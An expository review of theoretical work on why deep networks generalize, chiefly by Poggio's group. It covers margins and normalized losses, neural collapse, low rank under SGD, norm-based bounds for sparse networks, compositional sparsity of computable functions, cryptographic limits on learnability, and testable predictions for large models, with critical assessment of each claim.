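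Liao and colleagues went too far in concluding that classical bounds are surprisingly tight and that their result contradicts the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper. Normalization shrinks the outputs so much that every loss is close to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the loss from guessing among ten classes, so any two losses will be close to each other. On MNIST, the average output for the most likely class fell from about 60 to 0.027. Networks trained on random labels also lie close to the line, even though their training accuracy is perfect and their test accuracy is at chance. A small gap between normalized losses therefore does not guarantee a small gap between training and test classification errors.

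When the outputs are tiny, the loss is almost exactly ln 10 minus the average lead of the correct class over the mean output. The CIFAR-10 line passes, to within rounding, through the point where both losses equal ln 10, so the average lead on test photographs was about 84% of the lead on training photographs for every network. The training margin was therefore informative about test performance, at least among networks with the same architecture. It has not become a general predictor. Five years later, Xu and colleagues cited wider comparisons in which there was "little evidence so far" of a good correlation between generalization and either norms or margins.

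### Square loss and neural collapse

The 2020 papers attributed the tendency toward large margins to the endless growth of ρ. The square loss, the squared difference between output and label, doesn't produce that growth, because an output can overshoot its label. Poggio, Liao and Banburski conjectured that deep networks trained with the square loss would not converge to minimum-norm solutions. But other researchers' experiments showed that it works about as well as cross-entropy for classification. Poggio and Liao offered an explanation based on weight decay together with normalization of the layers in *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers* (2021).

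With labels of +1 and −1, a perfect fit means ρ·y·f_V(x) = 1 for every example. Every normalized margin then equals 1/ρ, so a small scale ρ means a large margin. In Xu and colleagues' experiments the largest margins were about 0.002, which requires a ρ of about 500. If training starts from a small ρ, ρ grows until a fit becomes possible, so training tends to reach solutions with small ρ before the many with larger ρ. Weight decay strengthens this tendency. But the analysis assumes that training avoids bad local minima, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach the solution with the smallest ρ, even with weight decay.

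The same work addressed neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho discovered in 2020. As Han, Papyan and Donoho (2021) describe it, late in training the last hidden layer's outputs for all the examples of a class converge to a single point. The points for different classes end up equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle if there are three classes, and the network assigns each input to the class with the nearest point. Xu and colleagues derived this for the square loss with weight decay and normalization. They write in their abstract that the proof needs no specific assumption, meaning that it avoids the common simplification of treating the last hidden layer's outputs as freely adjustable. The analysis still assumes that training converges to a global minimum. Collapse also describes only the training examples, so the outputs for new photographs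 need not land near the right point.

### Why small batches favor low rank

Weight decay and small batches also push weight matrices toward low rank. The derivation takes a few lines. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, one step of SGD changes a weight matrix W to

W − ηG − 2ηλW

where G is the gradient of the loss on the current batch. For a fully connected layer, a single example contributes a gradient of rank 1: a column of error signals, one for each unit, times a row of the layer's inputs. Averaging over B examples gives a G of rank at most B. If the matrix has stopped changing, then G = −2λW, and so W = −G/(2λ). The weight matrix is then proportional to the batch gradient and has rank at most B. With batches of eight, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix would have rank no higher than eight.

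That balance would have to hold for every batch at the same W, so all the batches would need identical gradients, which different photographs almost never produce. Xu and colleagues conclude that under SGD with weight decay, the weights generally never stop fluctuating.

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, proved a version that doesn't need exact balance. Each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2ηλ, so the influence of early steps fades exponentially. After enough steps the matrix is close to a sum of the last n batch gradients, and its rank is at most about nB. To get within a relative error ε, the rank needed is at most

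B·log(2/ε) / (2ηλ)

This limit doesn't depend on the width of the layer, but it is usually far too high to be useful. Galanti and colleagues trained a network with layers 10,000 units wide, using B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. At ε = 0.3, the limit on the rank is about 7,100, which is below the layers' width. With the more ordinary values B = 16 and λ = 0.0005, the limit is about 300,000, which is more than the full rank of any layer in that network.

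The experiments support the predicted directions of the effects on rank better than their predicted sizes. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the average rank fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect on rank. The connection with generalization is weaker. Smaller batches gave both lower rank and better test accuracy, but they also make training noisier, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of rank. The paper's abstract describes the effect on generalization as "marginal".

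*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) again found that stronger weight decay produces lower ranks, but it did not settle how important this effect is. Moderate weight decay could improve test performance, and networks with very strong weight decay still generalized at much lower rank. The paper also cites evidence that complicates the link between small norms and good generalization.

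### Sparse connections and tighter bounds

Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, connected generalization to the group's central theme of compositional sparsity. They published the work at NeurIPS that year as *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks*. Earlier bounds multiplied the norms of the full weight matrices. A convolutional layer's matrix repeats one small filter at d positions, so its norm is √d times the filter's norm, and these factors multiply from layer to layer.

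The new proof uses the norms of the filters themselves. It works down from the output, and at each layer it follows only the few units that feed into the current one. Ignoring a smaller term, the error of a network that fits N training examples perfectly is at most about

(ρ/√N) · (1 + √(2L·log 2k)) · √(P·s)

Here L is the number of layers, k is the largest number of inputs to a unit, P is the product of the layers' patch sizes, and s is the largest average squared size of a pixel. If the patches don't overlap, P equals the number of pixels, and P·s is roughly the squared size of a whole picture. For a binary tree with 1,024 inputs and ten layers, the new bound is smaller than the earlier one by a factor of about six million. The proof doesn't require weight sharing, which fits the group's view that locality matters more than weight sharing.

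Galanti and colleagues trained networks to tell two classes of CIFAR-like pictures apart, and computed ρ/√N:

| Training examples | ρ/√N, five layers | Actual gap | ρ/√N, six layers | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.45 | 0.182 | 12.4 | 0.210 |
| 5,000 | 0.967 | 0.019 | 4.22 | 0.028 |
| 182,394 | 0.152 | 0.003 | 0.607 | 0.002 |

For the five-layer network, the full bound is well above 1, and therefore vacuous, for any ordinary scaling of the pixels, even with the most examples. The abstract calls the bounds "almost non-vacuous", but ρ/√N is only one factor. The depth factor is at least 6, and four layers of 3-by-3 filters with overlapping patches contribute another √(9⁴) = 81. The theorem also assumes a perfect fit, while the network had a training error of about 3%. Xu and colleagues, who reported a related bound, say that it is "still vacuous" at normal training set sizes.

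The match between ρ/√N and the gap as N grows is also weak evidence, because ρ hardly changed beyond 2,000 examples and any constant divided by √N falls as N grows. Experiments on MNIST with a fixed number of examples are more informative. Deeper networks generally had both a lower ρ/√N and a smaller gap. Adding channels left both roughly unchanged, although the number of weights grew with the square of the number of channels.

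Galanti and colleagues take their results to suggest that compositional sparsity of the target function is critical to the success of deep networks. The theorem concerns only the network's connections. The target function matters indirectly, because a sparse network can fit the data with a small ρ only if the target's structure suits the network. The experiments didn't test this link because they didn't vary the target's structure.

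### Objections to norm-based bounds

In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter questioned whether bounds of this kind could ever explain generalization. They found that the norms in several existing bounds grow with the number of training examples, so the bounds can get worse even as the network generalizes better. Galanti and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their ρ stayed nearly constant, although they had fixed the norms of all layers but the last by hand.

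Nagarajan and Kolter also challenged uniform convergence itself, which bounds based on Rademacher complexity rely on. Such bounds limit the gap between training and test error for every network in a family at once, given a typical training set. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a slightly larger sphere with the same center, and it did well on new points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new set looked like a typical sample, yet the network got nearly all of it wrong. A uniform bound has to cover such pairs of networks and samples, so it must be almost vacuous even if the family contains only networks that SGD produces. Tightening the norms further may therefore not be enough, though the experiment doesn't prove that the same happens with photographs.

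Large comparisons were also discouraging. Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and compared more than 40 measures that might predict generalization. Several norm-based measures correlated negatively with generalization, so networks with worse bounds tended to generalize better. Galanti and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps increasing the norms after the network has fitted the data, so they used the square loss with normalized layers. Their explanation is plausible, but their evidence covers only a training method that few practitioners use.

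In late 2026 the main technical obstacle was still that most norm-based bounds depend on the product of the layers' norms. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026), which also proves guarantees for sparse networks, notes this dependence. It cites non-vacuous bounds for two-layer networks, but these use the average training error of many randomly perturbed networks instead of the training error of a single one. Converting them into guarantees for one trained network brings back a factor that grows with its width.

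## 2023–2026: computable functions, language models and testable predictions

In 2017, Poggio's group had only conjectures about why real tasks should be compositionally sparse. Poggio's 2022 memo *How Deep Sparse Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, revised in March 2023, replaced them with a theorem that every function a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. Poggio and Fraser's *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* (2024) presented the result to a wider mathematical audience, and Danhofer and colleagues wrote out a fuller proof in 2025. If the theorem covers the functions people want to learn, there is no need to appeal to physics or the cortex to explain their structure.

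### From a program to a network

A Turing machine's run of T steps can be laid out as a grid. Each row records the tape after one step, along with the head's position and the machine's state. The head moves at most one cell per step, so each cell depends only on the same cell and its two neighbors in the row above. The same update rule applies everywhere, and a small, fixed group of gates can compute it, so about T² such groups reproduce the whole computation. Danhofer and colleagues use a smaller construction with about T·log T gates. If a program takes n² steps on an input of n bits, a 1,000-bit input then needs roughly 20 million gates, ignoring constants.

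Some gates in the polynomial-size circuit may have many inputs, but a tree of two-input gates can replace each of them. The result is a computation graph with polynomially many constituent functions of arity 2, as the definition requires.

In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, Poggio (2025) turned the circuit into a network by replacing each gate with a small subnetwork. For bits x and y, one ReLU unit computes AND as max(0, x + y − 1), and 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) gives OR. The October 2025 paper lists GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, as the second author. Its main steps are textbook complexity theory, and its conclusion holds for functions of bits.

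### How far the theorem reaches

Real-valued functions are harder to cover. The 2017 approximation theorem assumes real inputs, smooth constituent functions and a graph that stays the same as the accuracy improves. The circuit argument produces a separate graph for each level of precision. Its network also takes bits as inputs, so something else has to convert the real numbers to bits first. A ReLU network can't do this exactly, because its output is continuous and the first binary digit of a number jumps at one half. Danhofer and colleagues nevertheless combine the two theorems directly, as if gates were smooth constituent functions.

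Poggio is more careful on this point in *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). He separates a "safe" result for inputs on a discrete grid from a "conditional" one for continuous inputs, and calls one consequence, the existence of small circuits, "tautological". He wrote these draft lectures with Gemini and ChatGPT, and warns readers that they contain errors.

Smoothness matters because low arity alone does not rule out any continuous function. Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that sums and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function. For eight inputs, his formula uses 17 outer functions and 136 inner ones. The inner functions have arity 1 but are too jagged for efficient approximation. Poggio discusses this case in the 2022 memo and concedes that compositional sparsity and efficient computability are equivalent only if the functions are smooth.

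The definition also needs a growing number of inputs, because "polynomially many" has no meaning for a single function of fixed size. Poggio and Fraser therefore have in mind a sequence of tasks, such as detecting a car in larger and larger images. In the October 2025 paper, Poggio keeps the number of real inputs fixed and increases only their precision. The polynomial in that theorem could contain a factor that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, the growth that matters for the curse of dimensionality. Counting all the input bits together avoids this problem.

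Depth also has to grow with the number of inputs. A graph with L levels and arity k can use at most k^L inputs, so a picture with a million pixels needs 20 levels of two-input functions. In the January 2026 perspective, Poggio defines compositional sparsity with a fixed depth, so even adding up n numbers wouldn't qualify. The slip is easy to fix, because a theorem later in the same document lets the depth grow polynomially. But a circuit that follows a program step by step can need about one layer per step, so a program that runs for a million steps may need a million layers, far more than language models have.

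Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, doubt that real prediction problems generally have this structure. Their counterexample is a body moving under the gravity of many others. Its path depends on all the masses jointly, so they conclude that a few functions with few inputs can't determine it. In Newtonian physics, however, the total force on a body is a sum of pairwise forces. With 1,000 bodies there are 499,500 pairs. A program can compute each pair's force, add up the results two at a time, and move every body forward by a short time step. Compositional sparsity limits the inputs of each constituent function, while the final output may depend on everything. (Forces don't add up in pairs in Einstein's theory, which Dominitz and Manski also mention. There, the reply would have to rely on field equations that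 relate only neighboring points.)

The example does show that the two theorems differ in practice. The motion of several bodies is often chaotic. If errors double with every unit of time, a forecast 100 units ahead needs about 100 extra binary digits. A program can handle those with modest extra computation, if someone can measure the starting positions that precisely. In the 2017 theorem, network size grows as a power of 1/ε, so reducing ε by a factor of 2^100 would require an impractically large network.

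The computability theorem excludes almost all functions. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign a yes or no to every string of 20 bits, but fewer than 2^24,000 circuits of 1,000 two-input gates, because each gate performs one of 16 operations on inputs from at most 1,020 places. But the theorem covers every function with a fast program, including good image classifiers, bad ones, and the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels, which also consist of additions, multiplications and ReLUs. So compositional sparsity can't distinguish the tasks that deep learning handles well from other computable tasks.

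In the January perspective, Poggio suggests that language and reasoning may be efficiently computable, while emotions, drives and the regulation of the body may not be. This would explain why AI has progressed faster on language and reasoning. He gives no example of a bodily process known to be this hard to simulate, and leaves the question open.

### Small circuits that nobody can learn

A function can have a short program and still be impossible to learn efficiently from examples. Danhofer and colleagues draw this conclusion from a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. The result assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The three cryptographers used a one-way function to construct functions with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can compute the outputs quickly,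 but without it, no polynomial-time test can tell them from coin flips. An efficient learner that predicted new outputs better than chance would be such a test, so no efficient learner can succeed, whatever network or training method it uses.

The construction is a composition. A short program turns one string of bits into two strings of the same length. The keyed function starts from the key and applies this program once for each input bit, keeping the first string if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. A 128-bit input takes 128 short steps in a row, so the circuit is small. Compositional sparsity guarantees that a network of modest size can represent this function, but no feasible training procedure will find the weights.

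This undermines Poggio's claim in the January perspective that gradient-based optimization avoids the curse of dimensionality because the number of parameters isn't exponential. The keyed functions don't need exponentially many parameters either. Poggio was more cautious in the 2025 paper with Danhofer and colleagues, which left open which computation graphs training can discover, how much help it needs, whether SGD alone can find the constituent functions, and what determines which of a function's many decompositions a network learns.

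The 1986 result concerns the worst case, and some sparse functions are easy to learn. Danhofer and colleagues cite a method that learns a Boolean polynomial with s terms in n variables from about s²n examples, or roughly 100,000 for ten terms and 1,000 variables. But Poggio needs an assumption beyond compositional sparsity to explain why practical tasks are learnable. He has proposed one about the training data and another about the target function.

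### Training data that show the steps

An autoregressive model predicts the next token, such as a word or part of one, from the tokens before it, then adds its prediction to the sequence and repeats the process. Large language models work this way. In 2023, Eran Malach proved that even a linear autoregressive model, whose predictor is far less powerful than theirs, can learn to compute any efficiently computable function, given a suitable training set.

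The training examples have to include the intermediate steps of the computation. Suppose the task is to find the parity of 500 bits out of 1,000, and the learner doesn't know which 500. If the examples contain only final answers, gradient descent gets almost no useful signal. If they also list the 499 two-bit parities in a binary tree, each new token depends on only two earlier ones. A linear predictor can't compute a two-bit parity directly, but it can compute OR and AND, and the parity is 1 exactly when OR is 1 and AND is 0. Listing the OR and AND values as well gives 1,497 tokens, each of which a linear predictor can compute from earlier ones.

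However, someone has to know the program to write such a training set, and for the keyed functions, the intermediate steps would reveal the secret. Poggio and Fraser accept this condition. They argue that simple transformers, the standard architecture for language models, can approximate any efficiently computable function if the training data reflect the steps of the computation. They leave open how well transformers perform when the data lack those steps.

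Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that ordinary text contains enough intermediate results. In chain of thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. If the conjecture is right, this would work because it splits a hard function into low-arity ones that the model can learn. It also eases the depth problem, since each new token gives the model another pass through its layers.

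Danhofer and colleagues offer limited evidence for this. They cite a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found internal activity corresponding to Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. So the model could chain two facts, but it did so inside the network, without written steps, and the experiment didn't measure how many inputs each step used. In their formal sketch of chain of thought, Danhofer and colleagues assume that the model's predictor breaks up into functions that each take few inputs, which is the main thing they need to show.

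Poggio and Fraser also conjecture that attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens influence each position, selects the few inputs that a constituent function needs. To predict the word after "The red apple fell from the", a model would rely mainly on "apple", "fell" and "from". They see a rough parallel in mathematics, where each statement in a proof usually follows from a few earlier ones. They thought it plausible that machines would soon produce at least simple proofs, and by late 2026 AI models were settling famous open problems. The forecast was correct, but the theory gave no way to estimate how quickly machines would improve or how hard a given theorem would be for them.

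### Genericity

In the other proposal, which concerns the target function, Poggio and Gabrieli assume that learnable functions are generic, meaning that their qualitative behavior doesn't depend on a special choice of origin for their inputs. They also assume that these functions' low-order components, such as linear terms, are strong enough to guide gradient descent.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the target is x₁x₂x₃. On average, this target is unrelated to any single input or any pair of inputs. A learner that looks for simple relationships first finds nothing, and there are 166,167,000 possible triples to search. Shifting the origin by a changes this:

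(x₁ + a)(x₂ + a)(x₃ + a) = x₁x₂x₃ + a(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + a²(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + a³

A learner can now use the linear terms to find the three inputs that matter, checking the 1,000 inputs one at a time. It can then use the pairs to find the triple. Targets whose simpler terms help a learner find the harder ones are called staircase functions. Danhofer and colleagues cite a proof that SGD can learn such functions in polynomial time if it trains specialized networks one layer at a time.

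The argument for genericity is that exact cancellation of the linear terms would be a coincidence, but the terms must also be large enough to detect. For a product of k inputs, the coefficient of each linear term is a^(k−1). With a = 0.5, this is 0.25 for three inputs, about 0.002 for ten, and about two millionths for twenty. Detecting a coefficient as small as the one for twenty inputs would take more than a hundred billion examples. A shift therefore helps most when few inputs interact. Consistent with this, Danhofer and colleagues report that decision trees with a depth of about log n (about ten for 1,000 inputs) have the staircase property if one randomly biases the probabilities of the input bits.

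Genericity thus has to be an assumption about how large the low-order terms are in real tasks, and Poggio hasn't shown that real tasks satisfy it. He describes its status inconsistently. In January 2026, Poggio and Gabrieli called it "more conjectural" than sparse compositionality. The prologue to the draft lectures calls both "logical inevitabilities", but a later chapter is titled "More on Genericity Conjecture" and includes a section on the missing ingredients.

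For gradient descent to explain natural intelligence as well, brains must be able to carry it out. In another chapter of the lectures, Poggio, Qianli Liao and Liu Ziyin propose a cortical circuit that assembles itself and learns by a generalized form of gradient descent.

### Predictions for large models

In the January perspective, Poggio makes a testable prediction about the feed-forward layers of transformers, each of which has two large weight matrices. He predicts that most of these weights can be pruned, or set to zero, with little loss of accuracy. The number left per unit should be roughly proportional to the arity k and shouldn't depend on the layer's width. For example, a matrix that connects 4,096 inputs to 16,384 units has 67 million weights. If each unit needed only ten inputs, about 164,000 weights would be enough, and the other 99.8% could be removed.

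Poggio says this is consistent with evidence that language models tolerate the removal of up to 99% of their weights "in some regimes", but cites no study for the figure. He adds that the pruning must align with the underlying compositional structure. This condition makes the prediction hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on pruning the wrong weights.

The prediction also doesn't follow from the theorem, which guarantees only that some sparse network computes the function. Training may find a dense network that computes the same function, and Poggio acknowledges in the same document that the sparse structure may not be explicit in a trained model. A unit might also depend on just ten features, each spread across thousands of numbers, so its weights would be dense even though its arity, counted in features, would be low.

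Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested whether gradient descent finds compositional solutions in much smaller networks. Each network drew a picture by taking the coordinates of each pixel and returning its color. The main targets were a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by evolving small networks. These evolved networks are sparse and have reusable parts, so compositional solutions are known to exist. Networks trained in the ordinary way reproduced the pictures closely, but their internal features were tangled.

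To look for better solutions, Do and colleagues repeatedly removed one of any two units with nearly identical outputs and retrained the rest. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343. They then changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score was the fraction of weights that passed this test. With the same number of weights, three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures, while the new method scored at least 0.05 on each and did better with better optimizers. The score therefore depended more on which connections remained than on how many. When they varied the network's depth by up to three layers in either direction, the score peaked at a different depth for each picture and fell quickly on both sides.

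The experiment used no transformers, and the score measures whether a picture stays recognizable, not whether arity is low. Even so, the results count against assuming that training finds a sparse decomposition just because one exists. Training one network on all three pictures destroyed the clean features, which is discouraging for models that learn many tasks at once.

Do and colleagues' theoretical explanation is weaker than their experiments. They argue that at the best width and depth, nearly all weight settings that fit the target are compositional, so training must find one. Their formula contradicts this. For the binary tree with seven constituent functions, the best network by that formula has three layers of 14 units each, and at most about 1.6 in a billion of its weight settings that fit the target are compositional.

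Poggio has also made a broader prediction, "that scaling laws alone will hit a wall". Scaling laws are empirical formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, training data and computing power increase. In a note on writing the draft lectures with AI, he reports that the models kept softening this and his other more radical claims. He doesn't say when the prediction will come true or what measurement would show that it had. Models have improved greatly since early 2026, but developers have changed their algorithms as well as their scale, so this progress doesn't settle what scale alone would have achieved. The computability theorem doesn't settle it either, because it guarantees that networks of moderate size exist for a task but doesn't limit what larger ones can learn.
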